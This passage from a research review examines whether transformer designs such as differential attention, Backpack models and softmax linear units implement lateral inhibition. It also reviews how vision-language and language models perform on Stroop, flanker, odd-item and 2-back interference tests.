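In the financial context, the river sense has a weight of −0.50, which lowers the logits of words such as "river" and "rivers". Its weight is also slightly negative in the river context, so the change in weight between contexts is more informative than the sign.

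Skianis and colleagues measured the benefit with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 24 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. With about 70 million parameters, the softmax Backpack scored 24.60, the differential one 23.52, and an ordinary transformer 21.09, so the new weights closed 31% of the gap between the softmax Backpack and the transformer. The improvement was far larger than the variation between training runs, but it shrank from 4.4% at this size to 2.5% at 350 million parameters.

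Several controls help to identify the cause:

| How the model computes sense weights | Perplexity | Share of the gain | Share of weight that is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 24.60 | – | 0% |
| One softmax map with a learned scale | 24.51 | 9% | 0% |
| Two softmax maps, added | 24.30 | 28% | 0% |
| Cog Attention | 24.72 | None | 39% |
| Two softmax maps, subtracted | 23.52 | 100% | 45% |

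Adding the two maps keeps the extra parameters but rules out negative weights, and it recovers only 28% of the gain. Skianis and colleagues conclude that signed weights account for roughly three quarters of the improvement. However, Cog Attention, which gives each weight the sign of its score, did no better than softmax, so the improvement also depended on how the model produced the negative weights. Each control was trained only once.

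The negative weights can help sort out an ambiguous word, as they do with "bank", but this doesn't seem to be their main use. When Skianis and colleagues removed them from the trained model, the loss rose by 2.45 after words with only one meaning and by 2.24 after words with eight or more. If the weights mainly suppressed wrong senses, the loss should have risen more after ambiguous words. The differential Backpack also had no advantage in a separate test of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, although models this small did little better than chance.

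### Why an ordinary transformer gains little

Skianis and colleagues also put differential attention into an ordinary transformer, where it only reduced perplexity from 21.09 to 21.00. They argue that an ordinary head can already subtract, because its value and output matrices can reverse the direction of what it copies. One head can therefore make "river" more likely when it attends to "bank" while another makes it less likely, and the queries determine which head attends. A Backpack adds fixed sense vectors directly to the prediction, so a softmax weight can change the size of a sense's contribution but not its direction.

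In an artificial task that illustrates the difference, the model had to output 1.5 times one token's vector minus half of another's. A single softmax map can produce only weighted averages of the two vectors, so it cannot reach this target. With one sense per token, the softmax Backpack had a squared error of 0.275 and the differential one had none. With 16 senses, the softmax error fell to 0.002, because the model could learn some sense vectors that pointed in opposite directions and cancelled. An exact solution existed with just two senses, but training did not find it.

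This last result fits an assumption that Ye and colleagues make about ordinary transformers. In theory, two heads could imitate differential attention if their output matrices were exact opposites, but training would have to bring two separate sets of parameters into that arrangement. Building in the subtraction might then help a model learn something it could already represent.

Kong and colleagues provide further evidence for this possibility. They took already trained models and subtracted from a head's output a learned transformation of that output, leaving the softmax weights non-negative. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the average score on 11 tasks rose from 60.2 to 64.2, while the best alternative method reached 61.9 with the same extra data. Two of the tasks account for about nine tenths of the improvement, so the benefit may not be general. If the transformation is an ordinary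 matrix, the head's output matrix could absorb it, so the change would not let the model compute anything new and any gain would come from easier training.

### Units that suppress one another

In differential attention, the second map, rather than a strong candidate, determines the amount of inhibition. Raising a position's score in that map lowers its own weight and raises every other position's weight. Other designs try to build in lateral inhibition.

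Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling*, use the simplest rule, which gives the highest-scoring position a weight of 1 and all the others 0. The units in their network communicate through brief pulses, or spikes, and the rule saves energy by avoiding the exponentials and division in softmax. On a standard set of language-understanding tasks, it scored 66.3%, compared with 66.8% for softmax and 55.4% for a version that used the raw scores. The rule also came close to softmax on question answering and commonsense reasoning, but all the scores there were near chance, so those comparisons are weak evidence.

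Zhou and colleagues describe the rule as lateral inhibition, and it reproduces the final state of a circuit in which one neuron silences the rest. But the network finds the winner by comparing scores, not through units that inhibit one another. A close second score also does not reduce the winner's weight. If two positions score 5.0 and 4.9, the first gets a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, just as they would if the second scored 0. During training, the network uses the gradient of softmax, because the winner-take-all rule has no useful gradient.

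Anthropic tried a form of mutual suppression in 2022, in the feedforward layers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, multiplied each unit's input by its softmax weight among the units in the layer:

output = *x* × softmax(*x*)

For example, if one of four units has an input of 4 and the others have 0, the active unit's output is about 3.8. If a second unit also has an input of 4, both outputs are about 2. Each unit reduces the other's own activity, which attention weights do not do.

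The aim was to make individual units easier to interpret by making the network less likely to spread a concept over many of them. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of units that a person could quickly find an explanation for rose from about 35% to 60%. The gain was much smaller in the 64-layer model, and Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about the measure, because it is based only on the text that activates a unit most strongly.

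The suppression also hurt performance, and a model with the new function alone did only as well as one 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues restored performance by adding a normalization step that rescales the layer's output to a standard size. This step cancels the softmax denominator exactly, so later layers receive the same signal as if each unit had computed *x* × exp(*x*) before the normalization. The units still share a standard total size, as they do after any such normalization, but the suppression that the softmax added is gone. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the normalization also lets concepts spread over many weakly active units again, where they are harder to find.

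Other designs use the language of inhibition more loosely. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (Van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi, 2026) describes an image model that computes a second map, largest where the attention scores are lowest, and subtracts it from the softmax map. The model then replaces negative results with a value close to zero and rescales the rest. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and equal strength for both maps, the weights change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to almost exactly 1, 0 and 0. The model attended more to the labelled object and less to the background. Because both maps come from the same scores, the inhibition sharpens the head's existing preference and cannot reverse it.

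*SpiLiFormer* (2025), a spiking image model, computes an excitatory and an inhibitory signal for each token and subtracts one from the other. The paper calls this lateral inhibition, but the subtraction happens within each token, so tokens don't suppress one another. Gao and colleagues use a third method, which raises attention weights to a power and rescales them to sum to one. With a power of 3, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.77 and 0.23. They compare this to recurrent lateral inhibition, but the network calculates the result in one step, without feedback.

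Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, added seven mechanisms borrowed from the brain, including lateral inhibition, to small networks that first memorise their training examples and only later learn the general rule. Keeping each unit's average activity in a suitable range helped most, followed by removing connections. Lateral inhibition had a smaller or less consistent effect.

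### The designs against the five criteria

Whether a design involves competition depends on which items count as candidates. In the differential Backpack, the candidates are the senses of one word. Each sense has its own pair of softmax maps, which divide attention among positions in the text, so the finance and river senses of "bank" do not divide a fixed total between them. The context can favour one sense and oppose the other, but a larger weight on the finance sense doesn't cause the smaller weight on the river sense.

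| Criterion | Differential attention (positions) | Differential Backpack (senses) | Winner-take-all (positions) | Softmax linear units (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual suppression | Partly: the second map has the reverse effect | Not built in | No: only the loser is weakened | Yes, before normalization |
| Separate bias signal | Yes | Yes | Yes | None built in |
| Bias matters mainly with a rival | Yes, by arithmetic | Not tested | Yes, by arithmetic | Does not apply |
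| Shared limited resource | Yes | No | Yes, a single place | Yes, before normalization |
| Loser's own representation fades | No | No | No | Weaker at once, with no time course |

Inhibited self-attention gets the same answers as an ordinary softmax head. None of the designs produces the time course seen in visual search. A design would need feedback between the candidates to reproduce it, or a series of layers that each weakened the losing candidate further.

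### What a successful addition can prove

If a model improves when researchers add inhibition, the ordinary model may still have had some inhibition, which the new part made stronger or easier to learn. GPT-2 small, for example, learned its inhibition heads without any special design. If adding inhibition makes no difference, as in the ordinary transformer that Skianis and colleagues tested, the model may already contain an equivalent, or it may not benefit from one. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from the perplexity scores alone.

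Removing the added part after training can also mislead. When Skianis and colleagues removed the negative weights from the trained differential Backpack, its perplexity rose from 23.5 to 350, whereas a model trained without negative weights scored 24.60. The rest of the network had adapted to the subtraction, so the removal measured how much that network depended on inhibition, not how much the task required it. Ablating an inhibition head in an ordinary language model can mislead in the same way.

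A more direct test would be to train ordinary and differential transformers on the same text and look for inhibition heads and copy suppression heads in both. If built-in subtraction does the same job as these heads, fewer of them should develop in the differential model, or they should have weaker effects. If they develop just as often, the two kinds of inhibition probably serve different purposes, even if both improve prediction.

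## Behavioural tests of interference and distraction

Psychologists often study attention by giving people a task with a distraction and counting their mistakes. Researchers now give similar tasks to transformers. They can test large commercial models whose weights are not public, but they usually record only the answers, not the internal signals that produced them.

### The Stroop task

In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of printed colour words. An item is congruent if the word and ink agree and incongruent if they differ, as when the word RED appears in blue and the right answer is "blue". People are slower and make more mistakes on incongruent items because reading is so well practised that they do it automatically.

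Patel, Wang and Fan (2025, *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet images of up to 40 items and asked them either to read the words or to name the colours. Some lists were congruent, some were incongruent and some mixed the two (Dolan, 2026, *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*). Others contained neutral office words or strings of the letter X.

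On incongruent lists, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly with five words, 57% with ten, 22% with 20 and 15% with 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76% with 20 words and 24% with 40. According to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*, people stay at about 95% even in tests that last up to an hour. On mixed lists, the models' accuracy on the incongruent words fell to almost zero. Yet both models read words almost perfectly and named colours well on congruent lists.

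The models also named the colours of X strings almost perfectly. This control suggests that they could identify the colours and track their position in the list, so the errors must depend on the words.

Patel and colleagues conclude that transformers lack executive control, which in people resolves conflicts between a goal and a stronger habit. Patel told Dolan that attention in a transformer can only reduce the weight of the automatic response, whereas executive control would inhibit it. But transformers can learn mechanisms that their designers did not build in, as GPT-2 small did with its inhibition heads.

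The model's own earlier answers could also explain why accuracy falls with length and why mixed lists are hardest. A model produces one answer at a time and can attend to the answers it has already given. If it reads a word instead of naming the ink, that mistake may make the next one more likely. In a mixed list, even correct answers can be ambiguous, because answering "red" to the word RED in red ink fits both reading and naming. A researcher could test this explanation by showing the same 40-word image many times and asking about one position each time. If accuracy recovered, the model's earlier answers would be the likely cause of the decline.

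A shorter test gives this explanation some support. In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Hu (2025) asked 13 models that accept images to name the ink colours of two words. 12 of them gave the correct answer for an incongruent second word a higher probability when the first word was also incongruent. Psychologists call this conflict adaptation and often take it as a sign, in people, that one conflict increases control for the next. Hu points out that the first conflict may simply make the task clearer to the model.

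### Larger and newer models

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found only slight improvements. GPT-5 could solve the task perfectly by writing and running code, but Patel regards this as avoiding the test, like a person blurring their vision to avoid reading the words. Patel also expects more training data to let models handle longer lists, but through practice at this task rather than a general form of control.

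Large models look better in studies that use single items. In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 47 models on the Stroop task, the flanker task and more realistic variants. In the flanker task, the model identifies a central symbol and ignores its neighbours. Average accuracy fell from 85% on congruent items to 57% on incongruent ones, but on the classic tasks the larger models did about equally well on both kinds of item.

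The effect returned when the researchers put two conflicts into one item. Smaller models then performed at chance on all items, while larger ones did better than chance on congruent items and worse than chance on incongruent ones. A score below chance means the distractor systematically pulled the model towards the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues argue that control can emerge through ordinary training, without the special task units built into earlier neural network models of the Stroop task. Their argument contradicts Patel's view that transformers need an explicit control mechanism, although single items don't test whether a model can keep to an instruction over a long list.

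Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, replaced the ink with a written colour label so that the task did not require vision. They tested 54 models with publicly available weights and compared them with published human results.

| | Congruent items | Incongruent items | Incongruent items answered with the word itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.6% |
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% | 4.2% |

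Conflict therefore causes errors even when the task requires no vision. In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict raised the error rate by only about 4 percentage points more than it did in people, and the confidence interval for this difference included zero.

The ordinary Stroop effect is therefore small or absent in many large models, but leading models still collapsed on long lists in September 2025. None of these studies tested the much stronger models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google released in 2026. The scores of 15% and 24% come from two old models and are weak evidence of a permanent limit on transformers.

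### Why the word wins

In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in CLIP, an older model that scores how well a caption matches an image. On incongruent items, CLIP chose the right caption for the word 98% of the time but for the ink colour only 20% of the time. When they replaced the colour words with invented ones such as GRIV, CLIP chose the right caption for the ink colour about 78% of the time.

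In CLIP's internal representation of the image, the vectors for words were about twice as long as those for ink colours. The ink-colour vectors pointed in similar directions to one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.79. Swapping one word's vector for another's always changed which of the two words CLIP preferred, but swapping ink-colour vectors changed the preferred colour in only 37% of cases.

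Under these conditions, a word could determine the answer without suppressing the ink colour. Suppose blue ink adds 3 to the score for "blue" and, because the colour vectors overlap, 2.4 to the score for "red". If the word RED adds another 2 to "red", then "red" scores 4.4 and is chosen, although the score for "blue" is still 3.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the wording of the task. Qwen2-VL, a model from 2024, scored between 24% and 97% across prompts. It scored 31% when the prompt told it to ignore the written word and 60% when a shorter prompt just asked for the ink colour. The instruction clearly biases the outcome, but a score from one prompt is a poor measure of how well a model can resolve conflict.

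A model's strong word associations can also interfere with its use of a new definition. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, gave 11 models temporary definitions, such as "doctor" meaning "forest", then measured how strongly they preferred "forest" to the familiar associate "hospital". A control prompt gave the same definition to a more neutral word, such as "class". On average, every model preferred the new meaning less strongly when the redefined word was one like "doctor" than when it was the control word. In three of four kinds of redefinition, this interference was greater when the model ordinarily had a stronger preference for the familiar associate. Biased competition predicts this, because a stronger rival should suppress the target more. But the same result would occur if the old association raised the score for "hospital" without lowering the score for "forest".

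Wang then copied activations from the control prompt into the conflict prompt in five small models, using redefinitions such as "small" meaning "big". Replacing the activations at three words restored almost all of the lost preference. When the activation for the new meaning came from a different item, the distractor's logit still fell, but the target's logit fell much further than it did with the matching activation. Restoring the preference therefore required maintaining support for the new meaning as well as lowering the distractor's logit.

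One experiment in Hu's study seems to address the third criterion, that a bias matters mainly when there is a rival. In a 4-billion-parameter model, ablating one group of features raised errors on an incongruent second word from 17.5% to 59.2% when the first word was congruent, and from 2.5% to 20.8% when it was incongruent. The ablation barely affected errors on congruent words. However, a model can get a congruent item right by reading the word instead of naming its colour, so the ablation might have damaged colour naming in general. Testing the ablated model on strings of Xs would help settle this, because they require colour naming but contain no conflicting word.

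### Finding the odd item out

People quickly notice a red shape among green ones, even if nobody has told them to look for it. In *Self-attention in Vision Transformers Performs Perceptual Grouping, Not Attention*, Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) tested whether attention in 11 vision transformers also picks out such items. These models divide an image into small patches and process each patch as a token.

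They first showed the models rows of shapes that alternated between two kinds, such as two colours. For each channel of an attention layer's output, they calculated

grouping index = |*A*₁ − *A*₂| / (*A*₁ + *A*₂)

where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the average outputs for the two kinds of shape. The index is 0 if the channel responds equally to both and 1 if it responds to only one. In the standard model, ViT, the average was above 0.2 in every layer, and most layers of the other models also scored clearly above zero. Mehrani and Tsotsos interpret this as grouping by similarity. They argue that the attention formula should produce it, because each patch takes in more content from patches that match it.

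The evidence for grouping is weaker than it looks, because a channel that responds more to red than to green would have a positive index even if attention had not grouped the shapes. To rule this out, the researchers would need to compare the index before and after the attention step. Attention also doesn't have to link similar items, because a head learns separate query and key matrices. For example, one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends from a country to a foreign city.

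The second test used 2,514 images, each with one odd shape in a grid of 49. The researchers averaged each layer's attention into a map, checked its highest point, masked that point and moved on to the next highest. By chance, this procedure would find the odd shape in ViT's map within 15 steps about 6% of the time and within 100 steps about 40% of the time. Most models' attention maps did no better than chance, although odd colours were easier to find than odd sizes or orientations. Maps of the models' features did better. In 2,001 photographs, the strongest response to a distractor usually exceeded the strongest response to the odd object.

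Mehrani and Tsotsos conclude that "attention" is the wrong name for what these layers do. The best reply is that the models were trained to classify or reconstruct images, and their input included no instruction to search for the odd item. Averaging could also hide a few channels that did single it out. The experiment is good evidence that self-attention doesn't automatically highlight unusual objects. It is much weaker evidence about biased competition, in which the task can favour an item that would not otherwise stand out.

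Self-supervised training may also change which objects attention favours. The exceptions in the photographs were the later layers of two BEiT models, which first learn without labels by predicting hidden parts of images. However, a third BEiT model began with the same kind of training and was not an exception.

### Interference from earlier items

In the 2-back task, a model sees a series of letters and has to decide whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. Some non-matching letters are lures, which repeat a letter that appeared a different number of places earlier. If earlier letters interfere, a model should mistake lures for matches more often than it does other non-matching letters.

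Hou and colleagues found this effect in both people and models, but the models also made many other errors. The models reported a match for 33% of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people. They responded "match" to true matches only 5 percentage points more often than to lures, compared with 37 points for people. Only the three models that reasoned before answering separated matches from lures better than people did. Many of the other models' errors therefore had little to do with the lures. Hou and colleagues also warn that finding the lure effect in both people and models does not establish that the same mechanism causes it.

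Accuracy also falls as the model has to look further back. Gong and Zhang, in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, suggest that self-attention may cause this decline. But looking further back also adds letters in between, so we can't tell its cause from the decline alone. Better evidence of interference comes from the letter-matching experiments in which removing the content of distracting letters improved performance.

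### Telling the explanations apart

Very different models can produce a Stroop effect. *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* (2025) reproduces it in a network with lateral connections between units, and CLIP shows it without such connections. In people, the effect reflects more than executive control. *Speed and Lateral Inhibition of Stimulus Processing Contribute to Individual Differences* links differences in Stroop performance to how people process the stimuli, including when they only look at them. Similar errors are therefore weak evidence that a model and a person share a mechanism.

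A better test would measure the internal signal for blue ink at each layer, first with a blue string of Xs and then with the word RED in blue. The main explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Signal for blue ink when the word RED replaces the Xs | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Poor perception | Weak in both cases | The model also makes errors on X strings |
| Learned habit | Unchanged | More practice at naming colours reduces the errors |
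| Overlapping representations | Any change appears as soon as the two signals combine | Colours with similar vectors cause more errors |
| Biased competition | Weakens over later layers | Conflicting ink also weakens the signal for the word |

The researcher could then strengthen the word signal at one layer. If the two representations only overlap, the measured ink signal will change immediately by a predictable amount. If they compete, the ink signal should fall further in later layers, and strengthening it should weaken the word signal in the same way. Changing the instruction from "name the ink" to "read the word" should reverse which signal persists. The effect should be much smaller when the image contains only an X string or a word in neutral ink.

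Some of these explanations can be true together. Years of reading may be why the word competes so strongly in people, and training on text could have the same effect in a model. But if the signal for the ink stayed intact while the model answered "red", habit or overlap would be enough to explain the error.
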